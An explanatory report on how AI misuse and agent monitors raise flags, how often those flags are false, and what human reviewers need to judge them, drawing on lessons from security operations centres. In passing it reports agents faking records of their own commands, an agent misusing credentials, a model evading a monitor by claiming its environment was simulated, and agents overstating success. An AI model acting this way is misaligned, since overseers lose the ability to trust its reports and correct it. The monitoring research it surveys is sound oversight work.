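# How AI safety monitors should justify their flags to human reviewers

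## What monitors, flags and justifications are

Companies that offer large AI models also run automatic systems, called monitors, that look for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. A monitor reads what people type into a model, what the model produces and sometimes the model's written reasoning or internal states. When it finds such signs, it raises a flag, which is a report that one conversation or session may be harmful. (Security teams call this an alert.) Some flags go to a human reviewer, who decides whether the flag is right and what should follow. Security and fraud teams call the reviewer an analyst. A flag's justification is everything sent with it to help the reviewer decide, which can range from a single number to a whole transcript with a written argument.

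*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate monitors for inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models, the most capable ones in use. There is much less agreement on what a reviewer should see beside a flag.

### What monitors watch

Part of monitoring is catching users who ask a chatbot for help with planning an attack, running a fraud or breaking into a network. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses against such misuse: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known harmful ones.

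AI companies now hand much of their own programming and research to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the concern that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could use this access to sabotage safety research. Companies therefore have a second model read transcripts of what the agents did and flag anything suspicious. This monitoring is offline, which means it happens after the action and cannot stop it.

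Reviewing a flagged user is quite different from reviewing a flagged agent. The user is a customer with privacy to protect who can appeal a ban, and OpenAI limits how much of the user's information its reviewers can see. An agent has no claim to privacy or appeal, and the reviewer can usually ask the colleague who gave it the task.

### Three kinds of monitor

A classifier is a trained model that gives an input a score for belonging to a category such as "harmful". *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a user's request, optionally with the assistant's answer, and returns fourteen numbers between 0 and 1, one for each type of harm in its policy. It writes no text, so a reviewer who receives its flag learns at most that the conversation scored, say, 0.93 for fraud.

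An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model uses internally to represent each token (a word or piece of a word). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to catch hacking. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. It produces a harm score at every token and raises a flag at the first token where the score passes a set limit, so it can give a reviewer a score and a place in the text. The place is useful, but a reviewer can easily read too much into it. The probe carries a memory of the earlier conversation, so the token where the score passes the limit may not be the one that mattered.

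A language-model monitor is a language model prompted or trained to read a transcript and judge it. Unlike a classifier or a probe, it can quote the suspicious line, summarise the session and give a reason, but developers do not always use that ability. The prompt in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) asks a monitor to rate an assistant's message for harm from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep only a number. For models run on their own machines, that number is the average of five runs. A reply that their software cannot parse counts as a 1, the rating for a completely safe message.

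The evidence is mixed on whether monitors that can write are more accurate than probes, which cannot. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences. When each could wrongly flag only 1% of the ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Alfano and colleagues report that the newer hacking probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language-model monitor, when wrong flags were limited to 5% of benign sessions. The tasks differ, so these figures do not settle which kind is better in general. But probes also need far less computation, about a millionth as much in the experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, because they reuse numbers that the watched model has already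 computed. A company may therefore have good grounds to choose a monitor that cannot explain its flags.

### From score to flag

A score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold. By default, Iris Content Guard flags an item if any of its fourteen scores is at least 0.5. A team can raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but the monitor will then miss more harmful items. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. When Ovalle and colleagues held the false positive rate to 5%, recall was 78.6% for requests and 93.2% for responses.

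In their daily work, reviewers notice precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. When harm is rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can produce many more false flags than true ones.

A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance of harm only if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten items with that score turn out to be harmful. A language model's scores can also be less useful than its verdicts. Judged by its verdicts on requests, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris Content Guard, at 88.5% against 88.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But when Ovalle and colleagues turned the model's confidence in its verdicts into a score and applied the 5% limit, it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. Reasoning models' scores tend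 to cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold and gives reviewers little basis for choosing which flag to open first.

Companies often arrange monitors in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more checks what the first flags. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this arrangement in 2026 to search its records for security incidents involving its own models. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, and the search found the four incidents that the company already knew about. Cascades complicate justifications because the model that writes the reason may not be the monitor that first raised the flag.

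### From flag to reviewer

Few flags reach a person. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a language model that checks the work of employees' coding agents and produces about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removes common false positives, a tool summarises the remaining flags, and a researcher reads the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. By April Anthropic was reporting about 50 manual reviews a week, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same figure for the summer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that a later filter can discard a correct flag, which has the same effect as the monitor missing the case.

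The reviewer first triages the flags that get through, quickly deciding whether to dismiss each one, act on it or escalate it to someone with more time, expertise or authority. When a ChatGPT user breaks the rules, acting can mean closing the account. OpenAI investigates further when it sees signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Flags on internal agents follow a different route. The trade site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations among tens of millions of internal coding sessions. The alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system.

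### A coding agent opens a credentials file

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, sees that the test cannot connect to a database, searches the project folder and opens a file named credentials.env, which holds passwords. A monitor flags the session.

The case is not far-fetched. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 has, very rarely, used login credentials in ways the user did not intend. But the bare facts leave open whether anything is wrong, and the reviewer has four things to find out:

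1. Did it happen? The agent may have opened the file or merely listed its name. The transcript normally settles this, though not always. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of them had learned to fake the record of their own commands. Investigators found such tricks in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, according to Charnock and colleagues.
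2. Was it allowed? The engineer may have told the agent to use that file, or the project's rules may forbid it. The command looks identical either way.
3. How bad is it? A dummy password for a test database is worth nothing to anyone. A password for the live customer database, sent to an outside server, is an emergency.
4. Who must act? Possibly nobody. Otherwise the engineer may have to change the password, or the security team may have to trace where it went, or the people who train the model may need to hear of a bad habit.

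### Why the monitor fired and what happened

None of those four questions is about the monitor, so it helps to split a justification into two parts. The explanation gives the reason the monitor fired. It might be an attribution, which divides the score among the words of the transcript, or a sentence written by a language model. The case evidence shows what happened, regardless of why the monitor fired. It includes the engineer's request, the command, the contents of the file, the agent's next steps and the rule that applies. The two are easy to confuse because a line such as "the agent opened credentials.env" can serve as either.

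Suppose the file in the example holds only a dummy password, and the project's instructions tell developers to load it before running tests. The flag is then a false alarm. Suppose also that the justification includes a score of 0.91, the command that opened the file, and a note that the score drops to 0.08 without that command. This is a good explanation because it is faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the monitor's output. But the reviewer cannot close the case, because the justification does not show what the file held or whether the agent had permission to open it.

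In the reverse case, the flag comes with a false explanation but enough evidence to judge it. The monitor writes that "the agent was collecting passwords to send to an outside server", but no such attempt occurred, and the monitor in fact reacts to any file with "credentials" in its name. The request, the project's instructions, the contents of the file and every later command are attached, so a reviewer who reads them can still dismiss the flag correctly within a minute or two. However, the false explanation may sway a reviewer who is too rushed to open the attachments, and an engineer trying to stop such false alarms will look for the wrong fault.

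### The disagreement

People disagree about how much effort should go into explanations. One side holds that people cannot judge or trust a flag that comes without a reason. A reviewer who sees only a score must either believe it or redo the monitor's work from the beginning, which is impractical in a session of several hundred steps. Believing the score invites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

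*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic in February 2025, supports this side. They objected that classifiers reduce each interaction to a single number, which hides harm that appears only in the aggregate. A request to click a button on a website, for example, might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Their system has a language model summarise each interaction, then summarise the summaries into a report on one user's activity, with citations to particular interactions. Reviewers read the report first. If it seemed to show a violation, they opened the cited interactions and also a random sample. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because the model that drew the conclusion also picked the citations. Much of what these reviewers received was case evidence. They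 used the summary to decide where to look and checked it against the original records.

The other side would rather work on sending fewer false flags and better case evidence, because every explanation takes time to read and a fluent one can mislead. Ovalle and colleagues built their classifier with reviewers' time in mind, but it cannot write reasons. They address overload with a threshold that fits the number of flags a team can handle. Anthropic's experience with its own staff also supports this view. Employees usually have to approve unfamiliar commands before a coding agent runs them, and Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The company thinks people probably stop being careful because the overwhelming majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. Attaching a reason to every command would not change that proportion.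 And if a bad command can get approved because it looks relevant, a plausible but false explanation could probably get a bad flag approved too.

The argument depends largely on whether reviewers who see an explanation decide better than reviewers who see the same case without one, and on how much extra time the explanation takes. Researchers can measure both, but AI companies have published little on this. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summary and human-review stages of its own pipeline. Much of the available evidence comes from fraud detection and from security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's computers and investigate alerts), where people have been sorting machine-made flags for decades.

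## How many flags are false and how much review they need

If an explanation takes a reviewer one extra minute per flag, it adds ten minutes of work a day when the monitor raises ten flags, and about 167 hours when it raises ten thousand. So before comparing kinds of justification, it helps to know how many flags reviewers get and what share of them are right. Both depend on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate.

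### Precision when harm is rare

Take N conversations with a base rate b, and a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f. There are bN harmful conversations, and the monitor catches rbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

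*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula to calculate precision at a base rate chosen to match real use.

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a company's model and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times lower than the strictest limit in the tests described earlier. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Its precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. At five minutes a flag, review takes about 840 hours, a day's work for 105 people. That is more than nine hours for each harmful conversation flagged.

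| Change to the example | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 842 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 91 |
| 1,000 conversations a day are harmful | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% | 908 |

Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, and nearly all flags come from the harmless ones, so even perfect recall would barely change the review queue. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless conversations.

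Most flags can be wrong even at much higher base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, which is 2,000 times the base rate in the example, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer invented references, but 9.3% of its flags would be right because it wrongly flagged far fewer real ones.

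A team can easily miss this problem in testing. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the monitor in the example would raise 900 true flags and one false one, for a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore also reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. To allow for bad luck in the sample, it calculates these figures from the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false positive rate. Otherwise, a monitor that raised no false flags in the test would appear to have 100% precision at any base rate. If a monitor flags none of 1,000 harmless test items, the confidence interval *SITO* uses still allows a false positive rate of up to 0.38%, which would mean about 38,000 false flags a day in the example.

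The base rate is usually a guess. A company knows about the harm it has found. To estimate the rest, it would have to read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged. If one in 100,000 of those is harmful, people would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find a single case.

A team can also decide first how much it can review, then send reviewers only the highest-scoring items. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on AI agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When reviewers could look at 10% of the runs, a small detector built on word counts and decision trees caught 72% of the false successes. The best language-model judge caught 13%, and picking runs at random would have caught about 10%. The judges tended to treat an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had finished the task. Even if they had written a fluent reason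 for every flag, reviewers would still have been reading mostly the wrong runs.

Half of the detector's flags were right, compared with 0.9% for a monitor looking for one harmful conversation in 100,000. The figures imply that false success occurred in about 7% of the runs, which made the detector's task much easier.

### Adding a second stage

A second monitor could check the 10,090 conversations flagged in the example. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 86 true flags and 500 false ones. Precision rises to about 15%, and review takes 49 hours a day, which is work for about six people. Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because the second monitor discards a few true flags, and it cannot recover the ten harmful conversations that the first one never flagged.

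This works because the two stages' rates multiply. Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95, and the overall false positive rate is 0.001 × 0.05. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers the use of language models to look for security holes, gives an example in which 5% of the candidate findings are real and a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. But multiplying the two monitors' separately measured rates is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* calls two stages from the same model family with different prompts "one detector with extra latency", because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

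In the worst case, the second monitor also flags every innocent conversation that the first one flagged. Reviewers then get 86 true flags and 10,000 false ones, which still take 840 hours to review. The company has paid for a second model that removes only true flags, so precision is slightly lower than before. If the second monitor keeps half of the false flags, precision is 1.7% and review takes about 424 hours.

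A team can underestimate how many false flags will remain if it tests the second monitor on ordinary traffic. That monitor may well flag only 5% of ordinary harmless conversations, but the harmless conversations it receives will be ones the first monitor flagged by mistake, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. The team has to measure the second monitor's false-flag rate on those conversations.

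A weak monitor can even improve a strong one's results if the two make independent mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a low-compute classifier followed by a high-compute one sometimes did slightly better than the high-compute one alone. They think the first classifier removed many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, and few harmful ones. They also warn that an attacker who can make the first classifier confidently label a prompt harmless never has to get past the second. So it makes sense to set the first threshold low and pass on a lot of harmless traffic. The average effort spent on a harmless item is then the effort of the first stage plus the effort of the second multiplied by the share passed on. When the second stage is a person who spends five minutes on each item, that share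 has to be tiny.

Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the model they watch. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, on the transcript of a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But a model's reasoning can also help a monitor. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm it was doing and written about it. A cascade might do better if one stage reads the reasoning, another reads only the actions, and either can send a case onward. That would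 catch more but also produce more false flags.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An activation probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

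Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In this system, a flag automatically stops the answer and does not send the case to a human reviewer. If people reviewed every flag, 10 million exchanges a day would produce 5,000 flags and over 400 hours of review. A false flag instead affects the user, who does not get an answer to a harmless question.

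When Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems side by side, the refusal rate was 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a cascade without a probe. On those figures, the new system's rate is about a third lower than the previous generation's, and adding the probe slightly increased refusals. The new rate is almost eight times lower only in the usual comparison, which is with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. The probe's main benefits were that the system used roughly an eighth of the computation of the cascade without it and was more resistant to attack.

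The share of traffic flagged includes any true flags, so it differs from the false positive rate, but it does set an upper limit on precision. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, as in the example, and the system caught every one, 100 of the 5,000 daily flags, or 2%, would be right. A company can accept that precision when a flag means one refused answer for a user, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts without further review.

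The probe and the classifier seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get past the safeguards. The probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than a smaller text classifier did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is good evidence that an activation monitor can catch what a text monitor misses, but weaker evidence about false flags, because all of these exchanges were attempts to obtain harmful answers.

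A probe that scores every token also has thousands of chances to be wrong in a single conversation. The researchers average the probe's output over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation, so that one wrong score doesn't block an answer. Monitors that judge each of an agent's actions separately have a similar problem. If such a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a harmless session of 300 actions has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts tokens, actions or whole sessions.

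### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents sends surprisingly few flags to people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor, a GPT-5.4 Thinking model, covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, commands and results. It then assigns a category and a severity, and suspicious cases go to a person. The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier came from five months of monitoring, in which no real session reached the highest severity.

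That is about seven alerts a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a little more than half an hour a day. OpenAI could spend an hour on every alert and still need only one person. In a queue this small, the reviewer has time to read a full transcript with the project's rules attached, so there is little need to shorten the material.

The small number does not by itself mean the monitor is accurate. Staff tests account for many of the alerts and raise the base rate, so precision could be lower on ordinary work than across all 1,000. Recall is even harder to judge. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but employees report only what they happen to notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

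The review workload depends heavily on how severe a flag must be before a person checks it. For the newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model write the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. The monitor then graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. It graded 34 of them (0.063%) at 3 or more, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It graded another 13.62% at 1 or 2, often for things like overstating success. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 34 serious ones would take under three hours, while reviewing the minor ones would take more than 600 hours.

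OpenAI reserves severity 4 for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests of the monitor, every severity 4 flag so far has been false. The level's precision on real work is therefore zero, as expected from the formula when the base rate is close to zero. Ignoring these flags would still be unwise, because they are few and a single true one would be an emergency.

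With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has also extended this kind of monitoring to its customers' agents, where the volume is much larger. The system can pause or end a conversation by itself. In some products the user then sees an explanation and a record of the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent may continue. This means the review is done by the user, who knows what the agent had permission to do, instead of by the company. But the user may be impatient to finish the task, and OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from giving a detailed explanation.

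### What a justification can change

The reviewer sees a justification only after the monitor has raised a flag, so the justification cannot change the precision of the queue. In the original example, 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct whether the reviewer sees a bare score or a page of evidence. A justification can change how long each flag takes to review and how often the reviewer judges the flag correctly.

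Suppose good case evidence cuts the time per flag from five minutes to two. The queue then takes 336 hours a day instead of 841, a large saving that still leaves work for 42 people. An explanation that adds a minute to every flag would cost another 168 hours. If the team has only 100 hours a day and opens flags in random order, it gets through 1,200 of them at five minutes each and finds about 11 harmful conversations. At two minutes each, it gets through 3,000 and finds about 27. The second monitor from the earlier example does far better than either. It lets the team read every remaining flag at the old speed in half the available time, with about 86 harmful conversations among them. For a team this overloaded, removing false flags should come before explaining them. (Opening the highest scores first would also help, if the scores are any good.)

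Reviewers' accuracy matters more than one might expect because they are in effect the last stage of the cascade. If reviewers uphold 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones, they would uphold 81 true flags and 500 false ones from the original queue, so only about 14% of the flags they upheld would be correct. If better evidence cut their mistakes on false flags from 5% to 1%, they would uphold 100 false flags instead of 500, and about 45% of upheld flags would be correct. With the second monitor in place, the same improvement would raise that figure from about 75% to 94%. Better case evidence can thus protect many innocent users without any change to the queue.

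Reviewers also dismiss correct flags. A long run of false alarms may encourage this, but it can also happen where real faults are common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the review of training environments, the tasks on which the company trains its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments and people reviewed each flag, but by the spring of 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. It stopped changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and put them back only after repairs. Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

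All of these calculations treat the reviewer's mistakes as independent of the monitor's, but a justification can make them dependent. A reviewer who reads only the monitor's account of a session may repeat the monitor's mistakes, much as Anthropic's monitor repeated those of Mythos 5.

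## How security analysts handle false alarms and which alerts they trust

In a security operations centre (SOC), a central platform called a SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the output of many tools. Some watch individual machines or log who signs in, while intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. The SIEM raises an alert when events match a rule, such as a run of failed logins followed by a successful one. A junior analyst then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a senior colleague, often following a playbook that sets out the steps for that kind of alert.

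Detecting an attack doesn't help if the people who receive the alert dismiss it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how attackers stole credit card data from customers of the US retailer Target in 2013. A detection tool that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million caught the malware. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to the security operations center (SOC) in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

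### What analysts mean by a false positive

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK, to learn how analysts tell real alerts from false ones. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey respondent likewise reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in every 200.

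Although analysts complained about false positives, only six of the 20 thought that current intrusion detection systems were inadequate. Seven disagreed and the rest were neutral. The interviews suggest this is because analysts use "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, no security event took place and the tool was wrong. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detected what its rule describes, but the activity was legitimate or the organisation had chosen to accept it. For example, a signature for outdated versions of Java may be right every time it fires, but it produces many alerts because many companies still run old Java.

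Some alerts are hard to classify as either benign triggers or false alarms. One SOC had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table". DROP TABLE is also an SQL command that deletes data from a database, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this as a benign trigger, but it could equally count as a false alarm, since nobody had sent a database command. The distinction matters in practice because a better rule would stop the furniture alerts, but better detection of old Java would not stop the Java alerts.

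A monitor of coding agents can produce both false alarms and benign triggers. It produces a false alarm if it flags an agent for opening a credentials file when the agent only listed the file's name. The earlier example, in which the agent opened a file that held only a dummy password, is a benign trigger.

### How common benign triggers are

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted false alarms at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security team has nine members. For their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, they sorted 14.4 million alerts that one network monitoring tool raised between December 2020 and July 2022.

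| Kind of alert | What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched legitimate activity | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | Nobody could establish the cause | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The tool's precision depends heavily on which alerts count as correct. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and 27% if failed attempts count too. If every alert that correctly matched its rule counts, precision is at least 76%. An AI monitor's precision also depends on this definition, so the number a company reports means little unless the company says which definition it used.

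The 1,114 alerts that make up the 0.01% came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from a single attack, in which someone got into a database server through an account with no password and used it to scan other machines. If software had grouped the related alerts, the analysts would have had three cases to review. The tool also missed attacks. The centre confirmed 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and Yang and colleagues conclude that these network alerts could not have caught four of them. Users reported two of those four.

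Sorting the alerts took a lot of local knowledge. Two of the centre's analysts went through every category with the researchers and listed machines whose suspicious behaviour had a legitimate explanation. About 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and never documented.

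The analyst needed to know who owned that scanner and whether anyone had approved it. Neither fact was among the rule's inputs, so no attribution could have revealed it. "This address is scanning our network" is a faithful, complete and true explanation of why the rule fired, but it would not have helped. The same limit applies, even with better explanation methods, whenever the harmless reason for an alert lies outside the data the monitor reads.

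The 49% figure may not hold elsewhere. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and about 2.5 million of its benign triggers were notices of logging failures unrelated to attacks. Without them, the share of benign triggers falls to about 38%, which is still far more than the share of true attacks.

### Which alerts analysts trust

The analysts in the Oxford interviews most valued alerts from rules they had written for their own organisation, especially rules that combined several data sources. They had little respect for commercial tools whose makers keep the detection logic secret. One incident responder complained of getting a single sentence about a generic filter. A lead analyst wanted to see the network traffic that the signature had matched and a few bytes after it, and said that without it "you're pretty blind". Both complaints came up under the heading of explanation, but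 the lead analyst was asking for case evidence.

Alahmadi and colleagues drew five properties of a good alert from these interviews:

- A reliable alert rests on features that do not change quickly. An internet address is a poor one, because attackers move. To judge reliability fairly, vendors should also count false alarms and benign triggers separately.
- An explainable alert lets an analyst who is no expert in machine learning see why the tool fired and judge when to distrust it.
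- An analytical alert supports the questions an investigator would ask next, such as whether the activity is still going on or which programs were running.
- A contextual alert comes with facts about the machines and the business. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic to another company before learning that its customer had just bought that company.
- A transferable alert can adapt to each organisation, since normal behaviour in one may be alarming in another.

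These are recommendations, and Alahmadi and colleagues did not build or test a system that follows them. Analysts may also trust their own rules too much. But the preference makes sense. Someone who wrote a rule for a particular network already knows why it fires and has allowed for local habits, so the alerts that analysts trusted most needed the least explaining.

### What overload does to reviewers

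*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three habits that analysts adopt when too many alerts arrive. They write blanket rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim the queue by severity, and rely too much on the scores their tools assign. The evidence for these claims is thin, though they sound plausible. Ndichu and colleagues attribute them to the Oxford study, whose closest finding is that 47% of the people surveyed process alerts by severity rating. More of them, 58%, said they used their knowledge of normal network activity. Sorting by severity can also be sensible, so the 47% figure doesn't show a bad habit.

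Suppression is easier to measure because it leaves a written record. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule is too noisy, a contributor can add an exclusion, which stops it from firing in a specific case, such as when a known backup program reads a disk. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that about 87% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against some attack technique as on other rules.

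Many of these exclusions would be easy to abuse. Among those that name a file path, an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64% by choosing the right file name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say that each exclusion was probably reasonable when someone added it, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. Their data come from shared public rules, not from a working SOC, and don't show whether attackers have used any of these exclusions.

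Pressure can also lead analysts to over-report. In the Oxford interviews, an engineer at a hired SOC said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer, so they reported a lot of them to be safe. The customer then has to deal with the false positives. The same could happen at an AI company that blamed reviewers for missed cases but never for needless escalations.

The most widely quoted figures on overload come from industry surveys and deserve less weight. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues cite a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that their team had more than it could handle. The sample is large, but the survey measured how staff felt rather than how much they had to do. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) repeat a figure from earlier publications that SOCs receive an average of 3,832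 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them, but they don't say what counted as ignored. At the Illinois centre, software handled 45% of the alerts without human involvement, and a loose definition might count all of those as ignored.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens. Designers of safety systems set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. Operators then lose trust, react more slowly, and respond less often. When trust is high, people rely more on the system.

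*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects people judging security alerts. The 52 volunteers came from a university's computing courses and its IT security office, and the analysis covers 51 of them. Each judged 50 alerts about accounts that had signed in from two distant cities too quickly for the user to have travelled between them. They could see details such as the number of failed logins and how likely it was that the user had disguised their location with a VPN. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

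Both groups caught most of the real cases, with medians of 83% and 86%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Its median precision was 33%, against 80% for the other group, but nearly all of that gap comes from its smaller share of real alerts rather than worse judgement. An analyst who escalates 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones will have a precision of 80% when half the alerts are real, and 39% when seven in 50 are. The two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, at 75% and 76%.

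The extra false alarms made people slower but did not clearly make them worse at judging alerts. One volunteer in the group with more false alarms described escalating many doubtful cases so that no threat would slip through, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. But each session lasted under an hour and the volunteers got no feedback on whether they were right, so they had little chance to lose faith in the alerts. The experiment cannot show what months of false alarms would do. An earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, on phishing emails, did find that people missed more real cases, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Real cases are at least that rare for many AI monitors.

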